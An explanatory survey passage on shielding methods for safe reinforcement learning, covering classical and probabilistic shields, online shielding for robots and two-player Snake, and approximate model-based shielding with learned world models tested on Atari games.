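# Online and model-based approximate shielding for deep reinforcement learning

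## What a shield needs to know, and why computing it in advance is costly

Shielding keeps a reinforcement learning agent from taking unsafe actions, both during and after training. The shield checks each action against a safety rule before it reaches the environment, and blocks or replaces the actions that fail. Classical shielding needs a model of the environment and analyses all of it before the agent takes its first step. Online shielding still needs to be given a model, but analyses only the situations that the agent is about to reach. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), a method by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, instead uses a model that a neural network learns from experience.

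### Reinforcement learning and unsafe exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, and the environment responds to each one with a new state and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The usual mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For learning, the MDP also includes a reward for each step.

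For example, a service robot might inspect machines in a factory where other robots carry parts through the same corridors, some of which are too narrow for two robots to pass. The state records where every robot is, and an action is a choice of the next corridor. The next state is partly random because the service robot cannot predict which way the others will turn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a factory of this kind, where the robot earns reward by reaching machines that need attention and must avoid collisions on the way.

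At first the robot doesn't know what its actions do, so it has to explore by trying them, and some end in a collision. A penalty for collisions helps only after the robot has already had some. The problem remains after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is still no guarantee that an agent following its best current knowledge will never choose an unsafe action.

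### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from two ingredients. One is a safety rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For the robot, the rule is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{collision}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". A rule is a safety rule if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. Such rules can also involve timing, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

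The shield also needs an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse model with finitely many states. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. It has to list what can happen, but it doesn't need probabilities.

A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game that the agent plays against the environment and wins if play never enters an unsafe state. To solve the game, the program works backwards from the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force play into the set, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the agent in this region, however the environment responds.

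The backward pass lets a shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second and may not flow out at all. At 94 litres the tank is not overflowing, but opening the valve could bring it to 100 before the valve can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Even this small example produces a game with 602 states. The robot faces the same problem at a narrow corridor when another robot is approaching from the far end. If neither can turn round inside, the shield has to prevent the collision at the entrance.

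Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the result:

- *Correctness.* Every sequence of events that agent, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the rule, and the shield always leaves at least one action available.
- *Minimal interference.* The shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction, and fits everything observed so far, could afterwards produce a violation no matter what the agent did.

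Both guarantees are relative to the abstraction. In the game used to construct the shield, any environment behaviour that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the agent, because the shield guarantees nothing when the environment does not match its model. If a transporter can reverse but the abstraction excludes this, the robots may collide even though the proof is still valid.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield (or pre-shield) removes the unsafe actions and lets the agent pick from the rest. A post-posed shield (or post-shield) checks the agent's choice and replaces it with a safe action if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, which modified versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding works with almost anything, including a policy that no longer learns, but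 during training it is unclear which action the reward should count towards. For example, if a robot chooses the left corridor and the shield sends it right, the reward could be assigned to either action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward of its replacement, and find that under either scheme the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

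### From forbidden to risky

A classical shield treats an improbable collision like a certain one. In a busy factory, where a transporter could turn the wrong way at any moment, this can rule out nearly every action, and the winning region may even be empty. Jansen and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no judgment of safety with a probability.

Their shield works on a safety-relevant model, an MDP that keeps the positions and movements of the robots and leaves out the rewards. Let $T$ be the set of unsafe states and $V_k(s)$ the lowest achievable probability of entering $T$ within $k$ steps from state $s$. For unsafe states $V_k(s) = 1$, and for all others $V_0(s) = 0$ and

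$$V_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The risk of taking action $a$ now, with a horizon of $h$ steps, is then

$$R_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{h-1}(s').$$

Model checkers, programs that verify properties of formal models, compute these numbers exactly. Because the first formula takes a minimum, it calculates the risk of an action assuming the safest possible choices at every later step.

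A threshold turns the risk into a verdict. Jansen and colleagues mainly use a relative threshold, here written κ (their own symbol is δ), and allow an action if

$$\kappa \cdot R_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} R_h(s,a').$$

Suppose three corridors carry collision risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With κ = 0.5, the shield allows any corridor with up to twice the lowest risk, so the first two stay open. With κ = 1 only the safest stays open, and with κ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Because this threshold is relative, it always leaves the robot at least one action. However, if one corridor is entirely free of risk over the horizon, any κ above zero blocks every corridor with even a tiny risk. The alternative is an absolute threshold λ, a fixed maximum such as 1%. This is easier to explain to a safety engineer, but at a crowded crossing every corridor may exceed it, and then the shield needs a fallback, usually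 the safest action available.

The computation covers only $h$ steps, partly because risk over an unlimited future is often a useless measure. If the robot cannot avoid a 0.1% chance of collision per step, the chance of at least one collision is about 63% over 1,000 steps and practically 100% over 10,000, so all actions look equally bad. The model also only approximates the factory, and its errors accumulate the further ahead the computation goes. Finally, a short horizon leaves fewer states to analyse.

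The drawback of a finite horizon is that the shield can let the agent walk into a trap just beyond it. Jansen and colleagues tested a ten-step horizon on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. On a small map with one ghost, shielding raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On a larger map with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. On the largest map, with four ghosts, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won a game, although the shielded one scored much better. Ten steps were not enough to keep Pac-Man from being encircled. Their second test, closer to a factory setting, used a forklift in a warehouse with narrow corridors and a crowded exit. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

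Probabilistic shields also lose a guarantee that the classical shield had, because actions that are each allowed on their own can together exceed the risk limit. A 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues gives the example of an agent that must keep its risk below 10% over four steps and has, at each step, a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time because the agent could still choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has a total risk of about 34%.

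No shield design removes this problem altogether. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield cannot both keep total risk below a given threshold and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose the permitted risk is 50%, and the robot is equally likely to reach either of two crossings. At each crossing, one corridor leads to certain collision and the other is safe. A policy that takes the bad corridor at only one crossing has a 50% risk, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always collides. The shield observes only the crossing where the robot is. To keep the risk within the limit, it must block the bad corridor at one or both crossings, which interferes with a permitted policy that takes the bad corridor only there. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep total risk below the threshold, but these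 have to take the agent's history into account or block more than strictly necessary.

### How the states multiply

In their original form, all of these constructions produce an offline shield, which has a verdict for every state and action before the agent moves. At runtime, the shield only looks up the verdict. The difficulty is the number of verdicts it must compute in advance.

On a map with 100 cells, one robot alone has 100 possible positions. But collisions depend on where everybody is, so the model needs a state for each combination of positions. With $m$ other robots there are $100^{m+1}$ of them:

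| Other robots | Combinations of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 10¹⁰ |

Jansen and colleagues also record whose turn it is to move, which multiplies the last figure by five. If robots commit to whole routes, the state must include what is left of each route. The shield also needs a risk value for every action in each state. At four actions per state and eight bytes per number, the 10¹⁰ combinations would fill 320 gigabytes even without the turn and route information. According to the 2025 review, current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, which is roughly the number produced by four other robots on a rather small map.

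Leaving out the rewards makes the model much smaller. In Pac-Man, each dot doubles the number of states because it can be present or eaten, but dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. For one of their mazes, Jansen and colleagues estimate 10⁵⁰ states for the full game and 10¹² for the safety-relevant model. Even 10¹² states are far too many to analyse at once, so they computed the shield separately for each position, ignored ghosts too far away to matter within ten steps, and treated the ghosts one at a time before combining the results. The largest maze still took 269,426 runs of the model checker and between five and six hours on a single processor core.

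Treating ghosts one at a time and adding up their minimum risks can understate the joint risk, because the safest route away from one pursuer may not be the safest route away from another. For example, a robot between two others may be able to escape either of them but not both. The error arises in crowded situations, where a shield is most useful.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured the computation time for a two-player version of the game Snake and found that it grows exponentially with the horizon. At horizons close to 30 steps, one analysis took more than ten seconds on average. They estimate that an offline shield, which would have to cover thousands of situations, would take days to compute and need a large database to store the result. Most of that computation would go into situations that the agent never meets, and it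 would have to be repeated if the floor plan changed.

### Two assumptions, not one

An offline shield assumes that the model is known and that a computer can analyse all of it beforehand. These assumptions are usually made together, but they fail for different reasons. The second fails when the analysis needs too much computing time or memory. Even with a perfect model of the factory, it may be impossible to work through 10¹⁰ states. Giving up the full analysis does not by itself make any single verdict less accurate, provided that the computation for the current situation finishes in time.

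The first problem is that the shield's guarantee depends on knowing the model. Even Jansen and colleagues did not have a completely known model. They watched the ghosts in small mazes, counted how often each ghost took each turn, and used the frequencies as probabilities, which the shield then treated as exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shielding methods still typically require the safety-relevant probabilities, which are seldom available in practice. They also show experimentally that a shield built on simple estimates of these probabilities can violate the safety requirement.

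A simulator is a middle case between a full model and no model. It can run the environment forward but doesn't list the states and probabilities. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. They then built a shield that needs only the game emulator and explores the states ahead up to a fixed bound. With neither a full model nor a simulator, the remaining option is to learn a model from experience, as AMBS does.

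| Case | What is available | How the shield obtains its verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model, analysed in full | Possible moves or their probabilities | Looks it up in a result computed beforehand | Alshiekh and colleagues; Jansen and colleagues |
| Known model, analysed on demand | The same | Computes it at runtime for states the agent may soon reach | Online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues |
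| Simulator only | A program that runs the environment forward | Explores future states up to a bound | Giacobbe and colleagues |
| Learned model | Experience from the environment | Samples possible futures from a trained network | AMBS, Goodall and Belardinelli |

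## Online shielding: checking the next decision while the agent is on its way

A robot that has just entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), the shield uses this time to compute which turns will be safe at the next crossing. It keeps the risk calculation of Jansen and colleagues, but builds only a small part of the model for each decision.

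### The floor plan and the other robots

The method starts from an arena, a graph whose nodes are locations and whose edges are single moves. Some nodes, such as crossings and corners, are decision locations. A task is a sequence of moves from one decision location to another, such as the length of a corridor. Once the agent has chosen a task, it completes it.

The shield also needs a behaviour model for every other robot, which gives the probability of each task that the robot might choose at each decision location. A designer can write these models from knowledge of the factory or estimate them from observations. In the basic version, the probabilities depend only on where that robot is. If a transporter turns left at some crossing in 70% of cases, the model uses that probability wherever the service robot is. Such a model cannot describe a robot that yields to the service robot or chases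 it. Könighofer and colleagues do not model these reactions, although they expect that richer models would hardly slow the computation.

The arena and the behaviour models together define the safety-relevant model. The robots take turns, moving one edge at a time, and a robot that has finished its task picks a new one. In a decision state, it is the agent's turn and the agent has no moves left in its current task.

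### One crossing at a time

Suppose the agent has just chosen a corridor that takes $\ell$ moves. The computation for the next crossing begins at once:

1. A program lists the situations in which the agent could arrive. The agent's own moves are settled for the next $\ell$ rounds, so only the choices of the other robots create branches.
2. From each possible arrival, the program continues for $h$ more rounds, in which every robot, including the agent, can choose new tasks.
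3. For each task $t$ available at the crossing, a model checker computes $\text{val}(t)$, the lowest achievable probability of a violation if the agent takes $t$ on arrival.
4. When the agent arrives, the shield removes the tasks that are too risky.

The first two steps produce a small MDP covering $\ell + h$ rounds. Each state includes the number of rounds played, so play can never return to an earlier state, and the model checker can process the states efficiently from last to first.

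Let $p(d)$ be the probability that the agent arrives in decision state $d$. Leaving aside collisions on the way there, which no choice at the crossing can prevent, the risk of a task is

$$\text{val}(t) = \sum_{d} p(d)\, R_h(d,t),$$

where $R_h(d,t)$ is the risk of taking $t$ in $d$, as defined earlier. The shield then applies the relative threshold and allows $t$ if

$$\kappa \cdot \text{val}(t) \le \min_{t'} \text{val}(t').$$

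With κ = 0.5 and risks of 2%, 3% and 20% for corridors A, B and C, the shield leaves A and B open and closes C.

These risks are averages over everything the other robots might do before the agent arrives. Corridor A's 2% could combine a 10% chance that a transporter turns into A with a 20% chance of a collision if it does. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recompute the shield whenever another robot has made a choice, if time allows. Recomputing takes little computation because the model checker can reuse the values from the first computation and start from the state that has occurred.

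In the example, suppose the transporter turns into corridor A and the other two risks stay the same. The risk of A rises to 20%, B becomes the safest corridor at 3%, and the shield allows only B. If the transporter turns elsewhere, the risk of A drops to zero and the shield blocks B as well, because a relative threshold allows no risk when a risk-free corridor is available. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, every benchmark had a risk-free policy, so a shield with this rule allowed no risky choice at any setting.

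Since κ is at most 1, the safest task always passes. An absolute threshold λ can block every task, and the 2020 paper warned against it for this reason. The 2022 extended version permits an absolute threshold but falls back on the safest task if none passes. In the original example with λ = 0.01, corridor A would stay open even though its risk is twice the limit.

### Two-player Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes move through a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. The crossings are the decision locations, and the shield must keep its snake from hitting itself or the other snake.

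For each of several horizons, 200 shield computations were timed. Up to a horizon of 17, even the slowest took less than a second. At a horizon of 20, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. At horizons near 30, the slowest took minutes, which is far too long for Snake but might suit a factory where a single task takes minutes.

The computation grows with the number of decision states that the agent and its opponent can reach within the horizon. If these numbers are $n_a$ and $n_e$, and the snakes have length $l$, the number of states is at most of the order of $h \cdot l^{n_a} \cdot l^{n_e}$, and each further snake adds another factor. This bound does not depend on the size of the map, so a huge map with long corridors can require less computation than a small one full of crossings. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 made little difference to the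 measured times.

For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for their offline Pac-Man shield. The comparison shows the order of magnitude, not a measured speed-up on the same problem.

Computing on demand also helps when the agent's current state is uncertain. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the shield must assess safety for each set of states that a perception system might report. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of classes the system distinguishes, but only a few may occur in operation.

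The first learning experiment used a simple Q-learning agent, which estimates the future reward of each action. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the safest corridors. During training, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. However, the shield stayed on during the first agent's test games, so we can't infer much from these results about what either agent had learned. The only feature this learner used was the distance to the next apple, so it had no information about where the other snake was.

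### What happens without the shield

The 2022 experiments address this with deep Q-learning, where a neural network receives the map, both snakes and the apples as input. One agent earned most of its reward from apples and kept its distance from the opponent. Another, Agent 3, earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for any win, which encouraged it to cut off the other snake at close range.

Könighofer and colleagues trained each agent for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with an ordinary shield, and with two versions of what they call an informed shield. An informed shield gives the learner a penalty of 100 points for every action it blocks, so the learner receives a warning without having to crash. All the shielded versions earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. The final policies of Agent 3 then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield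 at λ = 0.01:

| Training of Agent 3 | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

How an agent had trained made little difference when it played with a shield. Results ranged from 906 to 925 wins, but at a win rate near 91%, chance alone moves a result by about nine games in either direction, so this spread is weak evidence of a real difference. These agents never lost through a collision, only when the opponent finished its apples first. When agents played without a shield, the one that had trained without one was clearly the best.

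An ordinary shield stops the learner from taking a blocked action, so the learner never receives the penalty that would have followed. A corridor that leads to a crash can then look as good as a safe one. Informed shields add a penalty to correct this, and with λ = 0.01 it raised the number of unshielded wins from 698 to 776. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the rest of the gap. The informed shield penalises a choice that could lead to a collision some moves later, while an unshielded agent gets its penalty right after the move that causes the crash, so the connection is easier to learn.

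The shield may also have changed the agents' strategy. All three shielded versions of Agent 3 specialised in cutting off the opponent instead of collecting apples, which is a much better plan with a shield than without one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cautious agent also had more collisions after shielded training when the shield was removed. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training.

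### Late answers, short horizons and wrong models

Online shielding has no upper bound on its computation time, so the agent may reach the crossing before the shield has finished checking the next decision. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait and the average time between decisions is longer than the computation takes. Waiting must also be safe, and a robot standing at the end of a narrow corridor may be in somebody's way. If the agent must decide at every step, as in steering a car, the shield has almost no time to compute, and the small MDPs become large because every step adds branches.

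The horizon should at least exceed the distance between neighbouring decision locations, but this may not be enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests different horizons for a shield that allows an action if the agent can then stay safe with a probability of at least 95%. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a deferred risk. With every tested horizon up to 75 steps, the final policy took that road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, the share of unsafe runs fell to zero. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, safety improved gradually as the horizon grew. Increasing it from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe runs from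 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

The behaviour models are another weakness. If a transporter turns left more often than its model predicts, the model checker computes an exact probability for an inaccurate model of the factory. Recomputing after each turn corrects the transporter's position but not its predicted behaviour. Brorholt and colleagues partly address this by estimating the probabilities during training and computing a new shield every 1,000 episodes, although they still need to know which transitions are possible. They also let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, in 5% of steps. Otherwise, a cautious early shield can block safe actions because the agent has too little data on them, which prevents it from collecting more.

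Other recent work revises shields that use no probabilities. The method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) monitors whether the environment breaks the shield's assumptions. If it does, a program that infers logical rules from examples repairs the assumptions and builds a new shield. The repair can start only after an assumption has been broken. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, adapt a shield at runtime when goals change or actions become unavailable. Their shield also enforces goals that the agent must eventually reach, and a parameter sets how strongly it pushes the agent towards them.

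### From one decision to a whole run

Even with a perfect model, the small risks that a shield allows add up over a run. If an agent makes 100 decisions and each adds an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep the total below 5%, each decision could add only about 0.05%. The total may be lower, because decisions are seldom independent and successive horizons overlap, so the same danger can be counted more than once. It may also be higher, because the fallback allows actions with risks above λ and a relative threshold sets no maximum risk.

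A shield could instead limit the total directly, but it would sometimes have to block a policy that is within the limit, as the example of the two crossings showed. Heck and colleagues prove that this conflict can arise for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, and a model with five states is enough to produce it. A shield can always avoid the conflict only when the limit is zero, and the classical shield does so in that case.

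They also show that the relative threshold can be too permissive or too strict. For any κ and any total limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the shield allows a series of choices that no safe policy could make, and one in which it blocks a choice even though every policy consistent with the agent's choices so far is safe.

Heck and colleagues then construct shields that keep track of the agent's history. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$, and $R(s,a)$ the same probability after action $a$. Their optimistic shield adds up the avoidable risk that the agent has taken,

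$$\sum_k p_k \bigl(R(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of getting to step $k$ along this particular path. It lets the agent do as it likes until the sum would exceed the difference between the total limit and $V(s_0)$, the risk that was unavoidable from the start. The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on every path it did not take, and permits risky actions only once the agent has been careful enough to make up for this.

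In the example of the two crossings, with its limit of 50%, the shields behave as follows:

| Shield | Where it allows the bad corridor | Highest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | At both crossings | 100% |
| Pessimistic | At neither | 0% |
| Saturated | For example, only at the first | 50% |

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield always respects the limit, but in the experiments it was overly conservative. A saturated shield also respects the limit, and allowing anything more would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing it.

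The computable shield is an approximation that grows from data. The offline version starts by allowing only the safest choices, then goes through a log of past behaviour. It adds each recorded choice if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still stays within the risk limit. Every intermediate shield is safe and agrees with some saturated shield on the choices processed so far. The order of the log determines which saturated shield this is, so an unimportant early choice can use up risk that a later, useful one would need.

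The online version does the same with the agent's own experience, updating the shield after each episode. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. The total risk stays within the limit in every episode, whatever the agent does. Updating after every step would break this guarantee. The shield would allow a robot at the first crossing to take the bad corridor there, and would do the same for a robot at the second crossing. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but a policy that takes the bad corridor at either crossing would always collide.

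In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit on crash probability, an agent trained only for reward crashed with a probability of 24%. The classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. The online construction allowed 54% of actions with a crash probability of 16%, and the offline construction allowed 66% with a crash probability of 20%.

Heck and colleagues use "online" in a different sense from Könighofer and colleagues. Heck's method updates the set of allowed choices while the agent is running, but it first computes $V(s)$ for the entire model. This took less than a second for their largest benchmark, which has about 87,000 states. In a factory with 10¹⁰ combinations of positions, this step would require the advance analysis that online shielding avoids. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) also gives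 a strict guarantee on total risk, both during and after training, by adding information to the state and using it to restrict the agent's actions. That method, too, requires the safety-relevant probabilities to be known.

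## Shielding with a learned world model

AMBS samples possible futures from a neural network trained on the agent's own experience. It builds on two methods from 2021.

### From a simulator to a learned model

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) introduced bounded prescience shielding, which uses the game's emulator to look ahead. Before each move, the shield runs the game forward, by five steps in the main experiments, and blocks an action if every continuation leads to a violation. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so five steps can involve 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, action sequences. The search is usually much shorter because the shield first tries the moves the agent would make anyway and explores others only if those lead to a violation.

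With this shield, two agents that had already finished training followed every rule that requires only a few frames of foresight. In the shooting game Assault, for example, the gun overheats if the player fires too often, but the agent can prevent this by holding fire at the last moment. The shield could not help when the mistake comes long before the violation. In Bowling, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. One agent broke 26 of the rules in all 30 test games, with or without the shield.

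Latent shielding replaces the emulator with a world model. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) used the Dreamer agent in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*. Dreamer learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and to predict how this state changes after an action. He et al. added a network that classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. To check an action, the shield samples 10 or 20 short futures. If too many contain an unsafe state, it tries other actions until one passes, and picks one at random if none does.

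The shield looked two steps ahead in a grid world and six in a driving task. The world model also generated 15-step sequences, but only to train the policy. In a grid world with a fixed layout, latent shielding cut violations after training from 2.25 to 0.30 per episode, and violations during training from 2,306 to 1,262. A bounded prescience shield, which had access to the real environment, had no violations. On randomly generated grids, latent shielding reduced training violations only from 15,309 to 14,018.

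An overcautious early shield would block the exploration needed to correct it, so He and colleagues left the shield off at first and phased it in. They also gave the agent a negative reward for every violation and every intervention.

### The parts of AMBS

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extended latent shielding with a trained backup policy and a longer look-ahead, and dropped the phase-in and the negative rewards. Later that year, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presented the general method, AMBS.

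AMBS needs no model, simulator or backup controller in advance, but it does need an expert to define what counts as unsafe. At every step in the real environment, the agent receives labels for the current state, and a formula determines which combinations of labels are safe. For a self-driving car, the formula might be

$$\neg\textit{collision} \wedge (\textit{red-light} \Rightarrow \textit{stop}),$$

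meaning that the car must not collide and must stop at red lights. For the Atari games, the labels came from Giacobbe and colleagues, who had written programs that read the life counter, the score or the colours of particular pixels. The pixel programs took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. AMBS has no means of correcting such a mistake, because the labels are its only information about safety.

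The method has four learned parts:

- *World model.* This is DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. It predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends. AMBS adds a cost predictor, which learns to output 0 for safe states and a fixed cost $C$ for unsafe ones.
- *Task policy.* It learns to maximise reward, entirely on sequences that the world model generates.
- *Backup policy.* It learns in the same way, but minimises predicted cost and ignores reward. Where a reliable emergency action already exists, such as braking a car, designers can use that instead.
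- *Two safety critics.* Each estimates the future cost if the task policy continues from a given state. The shield uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the cost and make the shield too cautious.

Training alternates between updating all four parts on stored experience and running the shielded agent in the real environment to collect more. The task policy can practise without a shield inside the world model because violations there are harmless.

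### One shielding decision

The shield tests for Δ-bounded safety, the property that the next $n$ steps are all safe with probability at least 1 − Δ. It estimates this probability by sampling:

1. The task policy proposes an action $a$.
2. Starting from the current latent state, the world model applies $a$ and then continues with actions from the task policy, for 15 steps in all. It repeats this $m$ times, and chance makes the traces differ.
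3. For each trace, the shield adds up the predicted costs, giving later costs slightly less weight, and adds the lower critic's estimate for the final state. The trace counts as safe if the total stays below a threshold.
4. If the safe share of the traces is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes action $a$. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

The published settings are Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09 and $m$ = 512. The safe share must then be at least 0.99, or 507 of the 512 traces, so six unsafe traces are enough to block the action. The shield is much stricter than the nominal 10% risk suggests because ε adds a margin for errors in the estimate.

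The threshold in the third step is $\gamma^{T-1} C$, where $C$ is the cost of a violation, $T$ is the look-ahead in steps, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a cost once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.997, $T$ = 30 and $C$ = 10, the threshold is about 9.17. A violation has a discounted cost of 10 at the first step and 9.17 at step 30, so any violation that the model clearly predicts within this period makes the trace unsafe. The critics extend the look-ahead from 15 steps to 30, about two seconds of play in an Atari game, without further sampling, which is useful because a learned model's errors build up with every step.

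However, the critics estimate an average cost. Suppose a trace is safe for 15 steps but ends in a state from which the task policy has a 50% chance of soon causing a violation. An accurate critic estimates the cost at about 5, which is below the threshold, so the trace counts as safe. If all 512 traces end in such states, the safe share is 100% and the shield allows the action. The shield therefore reacts to violations beyond the sampled steps only when the critics' estimates imply a probability above about 90%.

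AMBS also differs from online shielding in that it assumes the agent will keep following its task policy after an action, while online shielding assumes the agent will act as safely as possible. Suppose a robot is about to enter a corridor. It could wait in a side bay there and collide in only 0.1% of cases, but its task policy drives straight on and collides in 20%. Online shielding assigns the corridor a risk of 0.1%, whereas AMBS finds that only about 410 of 512 traces are safe and blocks the corridor.

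With an accurate model and the same horizon and risk limit, the AMBS test is stricter, because the task policy can't be safer than the safest possible policy. Its results also change during training, since an unsafe early policy triggers many interventions where a better one would need none. However, AMBS does not check the backup policy's action. If the backup policy is still poorly trained, or the agent is already in a trap, the intervention may not prevent the violation.

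### Results on Atari games

The first 2023 study added the shield to DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and tested it on two games. In Assault, violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040.

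The DreamerV3 study covered five games, with 10 million interactions in each. It included plain DreamerV3 and a Lagrangian baseline, a version of DreamerV3 that has no shield but subtracts a penalty for predicted costs from the reward. The weight of the penalty rises while costs are above a limit.

| Game | Violations: DreamerV3 | Violations: AMBS | Violations: Lagrangian | Best score: DreamerV3 | Best score: AMBS | Best score: Lagrangian |
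|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 |

AMBS had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3, with reductions ranging from 21% in Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster. The Lagrangian baseline had more violations than plain DreamerV3 in both games. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the baseline may be more sensitive to its settings, which they kept the same for all games.

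Even so, AMBS had more than 10,000 violations in every game. It had about one violation per 900 interactions in KungFuMaster and one per 76 in the racing game Enduro, where the rule is not to crash. Rainbow and IQN, two agents without a world model or a shield, had fewer violations on Enduro (108,000 and 129,012, respectively) and slightly higher best scores. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game.

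Some violations are unavoidable because every part of AMBS starts untrained. The cost predictor can only learn what a crash looks like from states labelled as crashes. Brorholt and colleagues describe a related conflict for shields that learn transition probabilities, where the more cautious exploration needed to reduce violations during training can keep the agent from discovering a faster or safer policy.

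The scores may be higher because, in most of these games, a violation also loses the agent a life or ends a promising run, so an agent that avoids violations plays for longer and gets further. Goodall and Belardinelli likewise attribute the scores to safety rules that fit the goal of the game, and note that rules will not always do so. The size of the gains is uncertain, however, because each agent trained only once per game and the score comes from its single best episode. In Seaquest, the shield lowered the best score in the first study and raised it thirtyfold in the second, which used a different world model and a simpler safety rule.

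### When the best route is unsafe

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, tests the case where reward and safety conflict. A robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas, but the shortest route often crosses one. The robot receives camera images and sets two continuous controls instead of choosing from a list of actions.

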